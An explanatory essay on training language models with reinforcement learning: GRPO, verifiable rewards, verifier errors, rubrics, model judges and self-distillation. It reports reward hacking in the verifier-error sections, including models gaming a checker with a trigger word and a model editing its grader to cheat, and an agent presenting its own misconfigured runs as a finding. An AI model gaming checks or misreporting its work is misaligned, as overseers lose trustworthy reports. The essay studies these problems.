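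But a four-month lag is weak evidence for Patel's conclusion. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, it falls by a factor of 2.2 in four months. If it falls threefold a year, the four-month factor is 1.4. At the faster rate, a rival with about half the leader's compute could reach the same capability four months later without copying any outputs, if it kept up with the field's progress. Designs also spread by other routes. All the recipes Patel and Han tested were public, and DeepSeek describes its models in technical reports.

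How much Chinese developers owe to distillation was still disputed in 2026. The best-known case is DeepSeek, which came close to OpenAI's o1 within months, apparently with less training compute. According to an Epoch AI essay, this is less mysterious if software improves several-fold a year, "especially if there was a lot of distillation involved". The essay also credits the AI researcher Nathan Lambert with the view that distillation does not explain all of the catching up between Chinese and American models. On that view, how much of the leaders' progress came from data cannot be determined from the speed of catching up.

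Training on a leading model's outputs saves compute as well as data. When that model has learned to solve a problem through reinforcement learning, its developer may have paid for thousands of failed attempts before finding a good one. A rival who trains on the finished solution benefits from that search without paying for it.

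## Experiments with rewards that a program can check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model produces its own training material by trying to solve problems whose answers a program can check. Some attempts normally fail. RLVR needs very little human text, so it may be a way around a shortage of text. It works only if the model can already solve some of the problems and the check is hard to fool, and it uses a lot of computing power.

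### How GRPO turns attempts into updates

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published the recipe that much open work on reasoning models has since followed. Its algorithm is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model first writes several rollouts for one problem. A program checks each one, for example by comparing the final answer with the known answer or by running code against tests, and gives it a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO then compares each reward with those of the rest of the group:

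A_i = (r_i − m)/s

Here A_i is the advantage of rollout i, r_i is its reward, m is the group's average reward, and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how much they vary. Training makes every token in a rollout more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Other terms in the full formula limit how much the model can change.

Suppose the problem is to add the whole numbers from 1 to 40, and two of eight rollouts reach the right answer, 820. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The table gives the advantages for other numbers of correct rollouts.

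| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct rollout | Advantage of a wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalise |

A rare success changes the model much more than a routine one. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so if a correct rollout contains a mistake that the model later fixes, training reinforces the mistake along with the correction.

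Guo and colleagues applied GRPO directly to a pretrained model, with 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions at every step. Over 10,400 steps, the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition. This training gave it no human-written reasoning to imitate, but the released model, DeepSeek-R1, was also trained on some examples of readable, conversational reasoning. The researchers concluded that the key ingredients were "hard reasoning questions, a reliable verifier and sufficient computational resources", any of which can limit training.

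### Problems that always or never succeed

When all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from the problem, even though it has used the computing power for eight attempts.

A problem's pass rate, p, is the model's chance of solving it in one attempt. The chance that n rollouts all fail is (1 − p)^n. At a pass rate of 2 per cent, eight rollouts all fail 85 per cent of the time, and 64 rollouts still do 27 per cent of the time. A 90 per cent chance of at least one success takes 114 rollouts at that pass rate, and about 2,300 at a pass rate of 0.1 per cent. More computing power can therefore make some hard problems useful, but the number of rollouts needed rises steeply as the pass rate falls.

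Adjusting the advantage calculation doesn't help when every rollout in a group succeeds. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) describes adding artificial failures to such groups to make the rollouts' advantages positive again, but all the variants did worse than ordinary GRPO. The correct rollouts still had identical advantages, so training could not favor good solutions over clumsy ones.

### How little a grade conveys

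A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the result of a fair coin toss. When the outcome is predictable, it carries less:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail grade conveys an average of 1 bit when the model's pass rate is 50 per cent, and 0.14 bits when it is 2 per cent. Seeing a correct answer that the model would have given only 2 per cent of the time conveys 5.6 bits, 40 times as much as the average grade at that pass rate.

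Pretraining provides a signal at every token. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates this signal at about 3 bits per token for most of training. At that rate, 10,000 tokens of text would convey around 30,000 bits, while the grade for a rollout of the same length conveys at most one. If only 2 per cent of rollouts pass, the text conveys about 210,000 times as much information as the grade. Generating a rollout is also slower than processing existing text, because the model must produce tokens one after another. SemiAnalysis notes that developers may generate from a few to hundreds of rollouts for each question. By this argument, replacing text with RLVR makes the shortage of computing power worse.

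An obvious objection is that RLVR works much better than one would expect from these numbers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run produced about 5.3 million rollouts, so its correctness grades carried at most 5.3 million bits. At 3 bits per token, that equals 1.8 million tokens of text, or about 18 books. Yet the model's AIME score rose by 62 percentage points. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the run used 3.75 per cent as much compute as pretraining.

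*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, offers the explanation that most of the bits in pretraining help the model predict incidental details of text, whereas every bit of a reward concerns success at the task. It points out that fine-tuning a model on its own successful rollouts usually works less well than reinforcement learning, even though fine-tuning gives a signal at every token. If the number of bits determined the result, fine-tuning should work much better than reinforcement learning.

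The same explanation implies that a few bits can steer a model towards something it almost does already, but cannot teach it a language from scratch. Developers therefore use midtraining to raise the pass rate before reinforcement learning begins. Midtraining needs text or demonstrations, so RLVR reduces the need for human data but does not remove it.

### Whether RLVR adds abilities or sharpens existing ones

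If rewards convey so little, they may only make a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Models trained by RLVR beat their base models with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 per cent ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate run, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell.

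Training can make a model more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a base model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt. On average it solves 5 at the first attempt, and it almost certainly solves all 100 within 256 attempts. If training raises the chance to 90 per cent on 60 of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other 40, the model solves an average of 54 at the first attempt but at most 60 however many attempts it makes. The improvement in first attempts is still a large gain for most users, who can't tell which of 256 answers is right.

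Yue and colleagues also found that the base models were already quite likely to generate the trained models' solutions. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, raised pass@k at every k they tested, because it added solutions from the stronger model.

One objection is that a base model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reports that RLVR helps at every k when the reasoning must be right as well as the answer. But lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest problems it had solved in one set and found valid reasoning for 24. They saw the same reversal in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests.

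More recent results depend on the task. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 12 billion and 14 billion parameters on 48,000 mathematics problems. Usually, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. But on BoxNet, a reasoning task that the larger base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and pass@1024 from 34 to 51 per cent.

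Cheng and colleagues then compared the strategies the model used in 16 solutions to each question before training and 16 after. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, so training narrowed the range the model used. But 12.7 per cent of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16. Those strategies need not be new to the model, because a base model that uses a strategy 5 per cent of the time has a 44 per cent chance of not using it in 16 attempts.

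For short runs on models of this size, the evidence favours sharpening, with some wider coverage where the base model seldom succeeds. Longer training may do more. Khatri and colleagues cite the earlier ProRL project, where about 2,000 steps on a small model produced solution strategies that the base model lacked.

### What more computing power buys

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) measuring how results improve as reinforcement learning gets more compute. They described the share of held-out problems a model solves with an S-shaped curve:

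R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, C is the compute spent, and A is the ceiling the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on a model with 8 billion parameters. The fitted curve closely predicted the pass rate over the next 50,000 GPU-hours.

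In one experiment B was about 2, so training with three times C_mid achieves 90 per cent of the possible gain, and ten times C_mid achieves 99 per cent. Beyond that point, more compute adds almost nothing unless something raises the ceiling. Many changes to the training recipe only made the model reach the ceiling sooner. Longer rollouts, larger batches and a larger model raised it. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer also raised the ceiling, from 0.52 to 0.61 in one setup. Most of these changes need more computing power, so a flat curve alone doesn't mean that compute has stopped being the limit.

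The curve holds for a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. In the main mathematics runs, models trained repeatedly on the same set of about 53,000 problems. Khatri and colleagues did not measure how much additional problems would raise the ceiling. A developer would need to know this to choose between buying chips and buying tasks. Cheng and colleagues found that how well such curves predict later results depends on the mixture of training problems and on the test.

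### Skills that do not carry over

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, training on mathematics reliably improved only mathematics. The two models trained on identical problems, yet on many other tests one improved and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems improved programming but did not improve results in every subject. These results suggest that a developer can't rely on a single well-checked subject to improve a model's other abilities.

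Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the strategies that training favours. These strategies work on the practice problems, and the model then uses them on other tasks that resemble those problems. Performance improves if the strategy suits the new task and falls if the task needs one that training suppressed. Coverage therefore matters as much for reinforcement learning as it does for text, because a large supply of mathematics problems cannot replace practice in areas where the approach those problems favour is wrong.

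### Running short of useful problems

Even in mathematics, a large collection may contain few problems that a strong model can learn from. Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MagicBeanStalk*, pooled about 78,000 problems from widely used open datasets and had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, attempt each one eight times. The model solved about 81 per cent of the problems every time and never solved 6 per cent. Only 12 per cent produced the mixture of successes and failures that GRPO needs. In a controlled comparison, training on 862 such problems gave better results than training on 6,922 problems of the usual mixed difficulty.

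More computing power would partly relieve this shortage. Eight attempts often miss an occasional success or failure that more attempts would reveal. Longer attempts also help. On a harder subset of the problems, raising the limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens per attempt cut the share that the model never solved from 33 to 11 per cent. But more computing power can do little for problems that the model has mastered, and their number grows as the model improves.

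Lu and colleagues made new problems from those the model could not solve. A stronger model broke each problem into easier parts, wrote harder variants of the simplest parts and combined them into new problems. The team kept those that gpt-oss-120b solved sometimes but not always. Its average score on eight mathematics tests was 61.2. Further training on the original 78,000 problems raised that score by 1.1 points, training on the best selection from them raised it by 5.8, and training on the new problems raised it by 8.6. In finance, the team turned 340 expert-written questions into more than 14,000 problems, and training on those raised a small model's scores on two tests by 6.9 and 2.4 points.

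Hints can also make problems that a model cannot solve useful for training. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, Zhu and Han (2026) found that a model with 1.7 billion parameters failed all 64 attempts at 147 of 2,000 competition problems. After 1,200 steps of ordinary GRPO, it still failed all eight attempts at more than three quarters of the 147. When the original model, without this training, was given the first quarter of a stronger model's solution to each problem, the share it solved within eight attempts rose from 2 to 34 per cent. Training on 128 of these problems, with hints that gradually became shorter, gave an average score of 47.3 per cent across nine tests, compared with 44.3 per cent for ordinary GRPO on all 2,000 problems.

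Both methods rely on a stronger model, so some of the gain comes from distillation. Frontier developers have no stronger model to use, so they must find or buy problems at the edge of their models' ability, or generate enough rollouts that a few succeed on harder problems.

### What happens when the check is wrong

Verifiers make two kinds of mistake. A false negative rejects a correct answer, for example when a program expects "1/2" and the model writes "0.5". A false positive accepts a wrong one, for example when a faulty program passes an incomplete set of tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors and finds them common. In an audit of 226,000 answers that checkers had rejected, 38.5 per cent were correct. Researchers attacking the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, were able, for 28.5 per cent of the tasks they sampled,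 to find a patch that passed even though it was known to be wrong.

When errors are random, what matters is the gap between how often the verifier accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones:

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

Suppose a verifier rejects 30 per cent of right answers and accepts 20 per cent of wrong ones. Right answers then earn a reward 70 per cent of the time and wrong ones 20 per cent, and the difference between these rates, J, is 0.5. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that the model still learns, but more slowly, as long as J is above zero. If J is below zero, wrong answers earn rewards more often than right ones, and training makes the model worse.

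Some models tolerate a surprising amount of random error in their grades. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi summarise, Lv and colleagues reversed the grades for 40 per cent of the questions. A model with 7 billion parameters still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9 per cent when all the grades were right. Another model of similar size collapsed with only 30 per cent of the grades reversed, even though J was 0.4, so the theory is incomplete.

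Verifier errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic with a verifier that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to begin its answers with it. Every rollout then earned a reward, so the advantages disappeared and accuracy stalled at 64.3 per cent instead of reaching 85.6. When the word was "python", the model learned to write imitation code followed by an invented result, and accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent.

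This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the task the reward was meant to measure. The model doesn't have to intend it. If one of eight rollouts happens to contain the word and the other seven fail, that one gets the advantage of 2.65 from the table, and GRPO makes similar rollouts more likely. So a verifier that is almost always right at the start can still ruin a run, and Egashira and colleagues found that the verifier's initial error rate did not predict the outcome.

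Ordinary flaws can do less harm than these deliberate ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programming tests that accept some wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that the flaws raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on separate, stricter tests by only 0.2. Results are far worse when a model can edit the program that grades it. In one such experiment they review, the model cheated in 99.9 per cent of its attempts and properly solved 1.2 per cent of the tasks.

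A developer can compensate for a verifier's random errors by training for longer, which takes more computing power. But if the model can exploit an error, longer training only gives it more chances to find the error and learn to exploit it. In such cases, a better verifier can help more than any amount of extra computing power. Because of this risk, DeepSeek used fixed rules to judge reasoning instead of other models.

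### Mathematics as the strongest case

Mathematics has the most reliable verifier of any subject. In the programming language Lean, every step of a proof must follow from definitions, assumptions or earlier results, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that this check is much stricter than asking another model whether an argument looks convincing.

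AI made rapid progress in mathematics during 2026. In February, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have their models answer ten research-level questions that were unlikely to be in the training data. The models solved more than half, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten major open problems, produced by an unreleased version of its model Astra. In November, the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

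Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code with a four-page note and no paper, according to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The Lean community confirmed it within about a day. 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes the four checks, each of which rules out a different way of fooling Lean:

- Lean cannot tell whether a statement means what people think it means. Alpöge had proved the version already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which experts had examined long before.
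- The code had to compile in full, which takes about 100 gigabytes of memory. Dozens of people reported success, and their exported proof files were identical.
- A changed definition or an extra assumption hidden in the code could make a false proof pass. Two independent tools compared the result with a fresh copy of the statement and found no such change.
- The kernel itself could contain a bug, as it has in the past. Volunteers ran the proof through several independently written kernels, one of which accepted all of it in under 28 minutes.

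The first check is the most likely to fail elsewhere. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five collections of formal problems that reported more than 4,800 possible faults, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove. When a problem is badly translated, the program still grades the model's answer reliably, but it rewards the model for solving a different problem from the one intended.

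How much verification helped to find a proof depends on when the checking happened. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments, people used it to write them up, and only then did the model translate them into Lean for formal checking. OpenAI said the tokens needed to find the solutions cost about $2,000. Even if that leaves out some failed attempts, it suggests that the ability was in the trained model and did not come from a vast search in which Lean rejected millions of bad proofs. Alpöge's code proves the Riemann hypothesis, but it does not show how far Lean's feedback guided the search.

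Verification probably contributed more during training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rise on AIME is the clearest measurement, since checking final answers was almost the only new signal the model received. AIME problems are still some way from research, because a check on the final answer does not test the argument, and most open problems require a proof rather than a number. A proof checker can grade an attempt at a theorem that nobody has proved, so the developer needs no answer key. But it cannot supply a training signal when every attempt fails, so the developer still needs theorems of the right difficulty and enough computing power for the model to prove some of them.

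Mathematics also has a large written literature, and the developers had enormous computing resources. Measuring verification's contribution separately would require comparing two frontier models with the same pretraining and compute, only one of which had practised with reliable checks. Verification's role in establishing the Riemann result is much easier to judge, because a person reading one line of the proof every second, without a break, would need more than six months to finish it.

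## Experiments with feedback where no program can check the answer

No program can grade a legal memo the way a proof checker can grade an attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. Suppose a company asks whether it can enforce a contract clause that bars a departing engineer from joining a competitor. Several very different memos could be good answers. Experienced lawyers might disagree about which is best, and a court may not rule on the clause for years, if ever. Research plans and newspaper articles raise the same difficulties. To use reinforcement learning on such work, developers need a source of reward other than a verifier.

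People can judge work that no program can check, but they often disagree. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on office work, experts used detailed rubrics to compare AI and human work on about 1,300 tasks from 44 occupations (Axios, *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work*, 2025). According to the podcast Justified Posteriors, people agreed on which piece of work was better only 70 per cent of the time. If each comparison had one right answer and people's mistakes were independent, each person would have been right about 82 per cent of the time. Prolific, a company that sells human feedback to AI developers, tried to predict which of two responses people would prefer and was wrong 34 per cent of the time. Using a language model to make the prediction changed the accuracy by about one percentage point.

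### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric splits a vague question, such as whether a memo is good, into narrower ones that are easier to answer. A grader, normally another model, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

Each c is 1 if the answer meets its criterion and 0 otherwise, and each w is that criterion's weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that RLVR is the special case in which the only criterion is that the answer matches the known one.

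A rubric for the memo might give 3 points for naming the law that governs the contract, 3 for citing the leading case, 2 for discussing the best counterargument, 1 for a clear recommendation and 1 for plain language. The score has 11 possible values, so it can convey up to log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits, compared with at most one bit for a pass-or-fail grade. GRPO can also learn from eight memos that would all fail a strict test, because their rubric scores may still differ.

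The information comes from whoever writes the criteria and from the grader's ability to apply them. Experts write many rubrics by hand, but the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a method called QuRL that draws criteria for each question from web pages. Rubrics can also help where a program can check the answer. The survey describes rubrics that penalise bad reasoning steps in mathematical solutions, which a check of the final answer would miss. In another project it covers, combining verifiable rewards for closed questions with rubric rewards for open ones worked better than using either alone.

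A rubric gives no weight to anything it leaves out. A memo that cites the leading case but misreads it, and confidently recommends a hopeless lawsuit, could earn all 10 points. A careful memo that withholds a recommendation until the client sends the full contract would earn 9. Training against this rubric would therefore favour the worse memo. The developer could add a criterion for reading the case correctly, but then the grader would need much of the legal expertise that the rubric was supposed to make unnecessary.

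Work can also meet most of a rubric and still be unacceptable. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards for human employees. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised all of their work if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, which would have earned credit under a criterion such as "states a clear main finding".

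A developer could reward only work that meets every criterion, but the rewards would be rare. If a model meets each of 20 criteria 80 per cent of the time, independently, only 1.2 per cent of its attempts meet them all, and all eight attempts in a group fail 91 per cent of the time. Partial credit gives the model something to learn from, but it also rewards work that nobody would accept.

### Model judges

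A model judge reads one answer and scores it, or reads two and picks the better one. An ordinary reward model produces only a number. A generative reward model writes an assessment before its verdict, so it can use more computing power on difficult cases. Both kinds rely on what they learned in training and on any human ratings the developer adds.

Human ratings can considerably improve a model judge. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) describes a study in which researchers asked the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints to rate ideas that language models had derived from their own papers. The researchers received 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists. Existing model judges agreed only weakly with these ratings, and giving the judges retrieved literature or a scientist's persona helped little. The researchers then trained a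 reward model with 14 billion parameters on the ratings. It beat leading models by up to 27 per cent and closed the gap to the consistency of human peer reviewers.

The scientists also favoured ideas that resembled their own, and gave more weight to how probable an idea was than to how new it was. A model trained heavily to maximise such ratings could earn high rewards by proposing safe ideas close to what its raters had already done.

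Judges also have biases. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce a model's preference for its own work and sometimes increased it. This preference seems to vary with the material being judged. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) had models with different trained characters score the same stories. The scores depended on the judge's character, but judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly.

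In November 2026, Epoch AI repeated its test of real work and found that none of six models met the employee standard (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...*). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. If such a model supplied the rewards for its own training, it would reinforce its present habits even when a better human example was available.

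When a developer relies heavily on an imperfect judge to pick the best answers, part of the apparent gain is error. Suppose that the judge's errors are unrelated to the quality of the answers, vary as much as quality does and follow the same bell curve. Picking the best of 16 answers with a perfect judge would raise quality by an average of 1.77 standard deviations. With the imperfect judge, the chosen answer would on average appear 2.5 standard deviations of quality better than a typical answer but would really be only 1.25 better, so half of the apparent gain would be error.

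Training can do worse than this because it changes which answers the model produces. If the judge overrates confident prose, the model will write more of it, and the judge's errors will become related to the answers. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments with a faulty verifier, models learned to exploit a single word.

### How well models judge research

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

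Before the discussion, the researchers agreed on only 53 per cent of comparisons, barely above chance. Agreement reached 68 per cent for revised scores in which a researcher expressed strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points and limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred choice 77 per cent of the time, based on combining scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 per cent.

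The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of the pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The others scored between about 41 per cent and the high fifties. With so few pairs, the margin of error is around 10 points, so even Fable 5 was only narrowly above chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

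A developer could use more computing power to reduce the errors if they were random, but copies of one model share its biases, so their judgments are not independent. A majority of five independent judges, each right 77 per cent of the time, would be right about 92 per cent of the time. Matching that with independent judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time would take about 45 of them. Longer reasoning raised Fable 5's accuracy from 48 to 60 per cent, but Fable 5 was the only one of the five models tested this way to improve both when comparing proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

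Some of the models' errors in TASTE were systematic. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the research question, even though judges were instructed not to focus on this. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

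On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 69 per cent of the time. If that figure and the overall 60 per cent come from the same runs, it agreed on only about a quarter of the 18. Using a judge with that record as a source of rewards would train a model in the wrong direction on comparisons like these, and asking the judge more often would not help.

TASTE measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong. If a model recognised a promising proposal that the researchers had underrated, the test would count this as an error. The researchers had 90 minutes to assess the 15 proposals for five questions, or six minutes per proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that they had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

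Models look much better when experimental results determine their score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight research problems and let them design a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. It scored models and humans by how much computing power their experiments needed to reach a given result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each task (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). Unlike a judge in TASTE, a model in TasteVal can see a poor idea fail and try another.

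TasteVal also gives models the problem, and choosing one may be harder for them. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than the published work of a leading political scientist but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with papers that researchers published later, found almost the reverse. The proposals matched the papers in broad direction but much less in concrete approach. However, its measure counts any proposal that nobody pursued as a miss, however good it was. Citations are another possible substitute for quality. *TastyBench* found that models were poor at predicting how quickly papers would gain citations, but it suggests that the measure itself may be flawed.

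### Tasks that a model sets for itself

In self-play, a model generates its own practice. *Absolute Zero* (2025) has one language model alternate between setting programming tasks and solving them. To set a task, the model looks at a few earlier tasks, then writes a short new program and an input for it. A code executor runs the program and records the output, rejecting any program that is invalid, unsafe or gives different results when rerun.

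Suppose the program doubles a number and adds 3, so an input of 4 gives 11. The system can ask the model to predict the output from the program and the input, to find an input that gives 11, or to write the program from a description and several pairs of inputs and outputs. The executor provides the correct answers, so nobody has to write the tasks or the solutions.

*Absolute Zero* gets its new information from running programs. It removes the need for human tasks but still relies on a verifier, so it cannot be applied unchanged to legal memos. A model could invent a client and a dispute, but another model would have to judge the advice, with all the weaknesses of model judges.

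Self-play can also drift towards useless practice. If the task setter earns a reward whenever the solver fails, it can collect that reward by writing a program with 200 pointless steps of arithmetic. Rewarding only tasks that the solver sometimes completes would exclude impossible tasks, but not pointless ones of medium difficulty.

### Agreement among a model's own answers

Internal signals require no outside judge. A developer can have a model answer the same question many times and treat the most common answer as correct, or reward the model for being confident. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) lists solutions chosen by majority vote among the training signals that need no external supervision. Majority voting can work because correct lines of reasoning often lead to the same answer, while mistakes may lead to many different ones.

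But the model may also make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose it answers one question correctly 60 per cent of the time and gives the same wrong answer the rest of the time. The majority answer from nine attempts is then right 73 per cent of the time. If it answers another question correctly only 40 per cent of the time, again with a single wrong alternative, the majority is right 27 per cent of the time. Training on the majority answer tends to push the model towards always getting the first question right and the second wrong. The training signal comes entirely from the model's existing tendencies, so average accuracy rises only if the majority is right often enough to begin with.

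With enough optimisation, a model can score well on agreement or confidence even if its answers have nothing to do with the question. A model that gave the same answer to every question would agree with itself perfectly and could be completely confident. Majority voting is also hard to apply to long documents, because a person or a model must decide which documents count as the same answer. For example, two legal memos can both call a clause enforceable, but for incompatible reasons.

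### Learning from a copy with more context

Models usually answer better when their prompt contains helpful material, such as a worked solution. On-policy self-distillation is meant to make that improvement permanent. One copy of the model, the teacher, is given a problem together with this material, while another copy, the student, is given only the problem.

*Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) describes the training step. The student writes an answer without help. Both copies then process that answer, and at each position they assign a probability to every possible next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing

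Σ q(v) × ln(q(v)/p(v))

where q(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, p(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens.

Suppose the student has written "The clause is probably" and gives "enforceable" a probability of 70 per cent and "void" 30 per cent. The teacher, whose prompt includes a senior lawyer's memo, gives them 20 and 80 per cent. The sum is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.7) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.3) = 0.53, and it falls to zero when the two copies agree. The student gets a signal like this at every token, whereas RLVR gives one grade for a whole rollout. The student also learns from text it wrote itself, including its mistakes. The teacher need not be a stronger model, so developers of frontier models can use the method.

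Recent experiments cast doubt on the idea that the information comes from the extra material. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) gave the teacher reasoning, written by a larger model or by the model itself, that ended in either a right or a wrong answer. For comparison, it also fine-tuned models directly on the same reasoning. It concludes that self-distillation does not need verified material. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) argues that the material acts as a switch for thinking.

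If that is right, self-distillation could be used for tasks with no checkable answer. But it would mostly bring out abilities the model already has, much as Yue and colleagues found for RLVR. It could not give the model facts it had never encountered, such as a new court decision.

The benefit also depends on the student's training attempts. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) found, in two model families, that changing these attempts could reverse the effect of the extra material, even when the material stayed the same. Training the student too hard to match the teacher could also teach it to assert conclusions without working them out, because a teacher that has seen the conclusion may assign a high probability to stating it at once.

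*Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (2026) takes the extra material from the agent's current attempt and earlier experience, and keeps updating it. The material can add new information if something outside the model responded to those attempts, for example with an error message.

A related method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, teaches a model from its previous mistakes. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents that had never seen the method to invent a training technique that worked as well. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best attempts achieved 15 per cent of the method's gain. According to the article's subtitle, AI "will claim otherwise", which is another reason not to let agents grade their own research.

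### Whether checking is easier than doing

Rubrics and model judges are attractive partly because checking work seems easier than doing it. If a model can recognise good work that it cannot yet produce, its judgement can train it to improve. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check, and a formal proof in Lean is also easier to check than to write.

In an August 2026 study at Anthropic, AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten measurable failures in small models, such as deception. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The agents could test each idea against a benchmark, unlike the models that judged proposals in *TASTE*.

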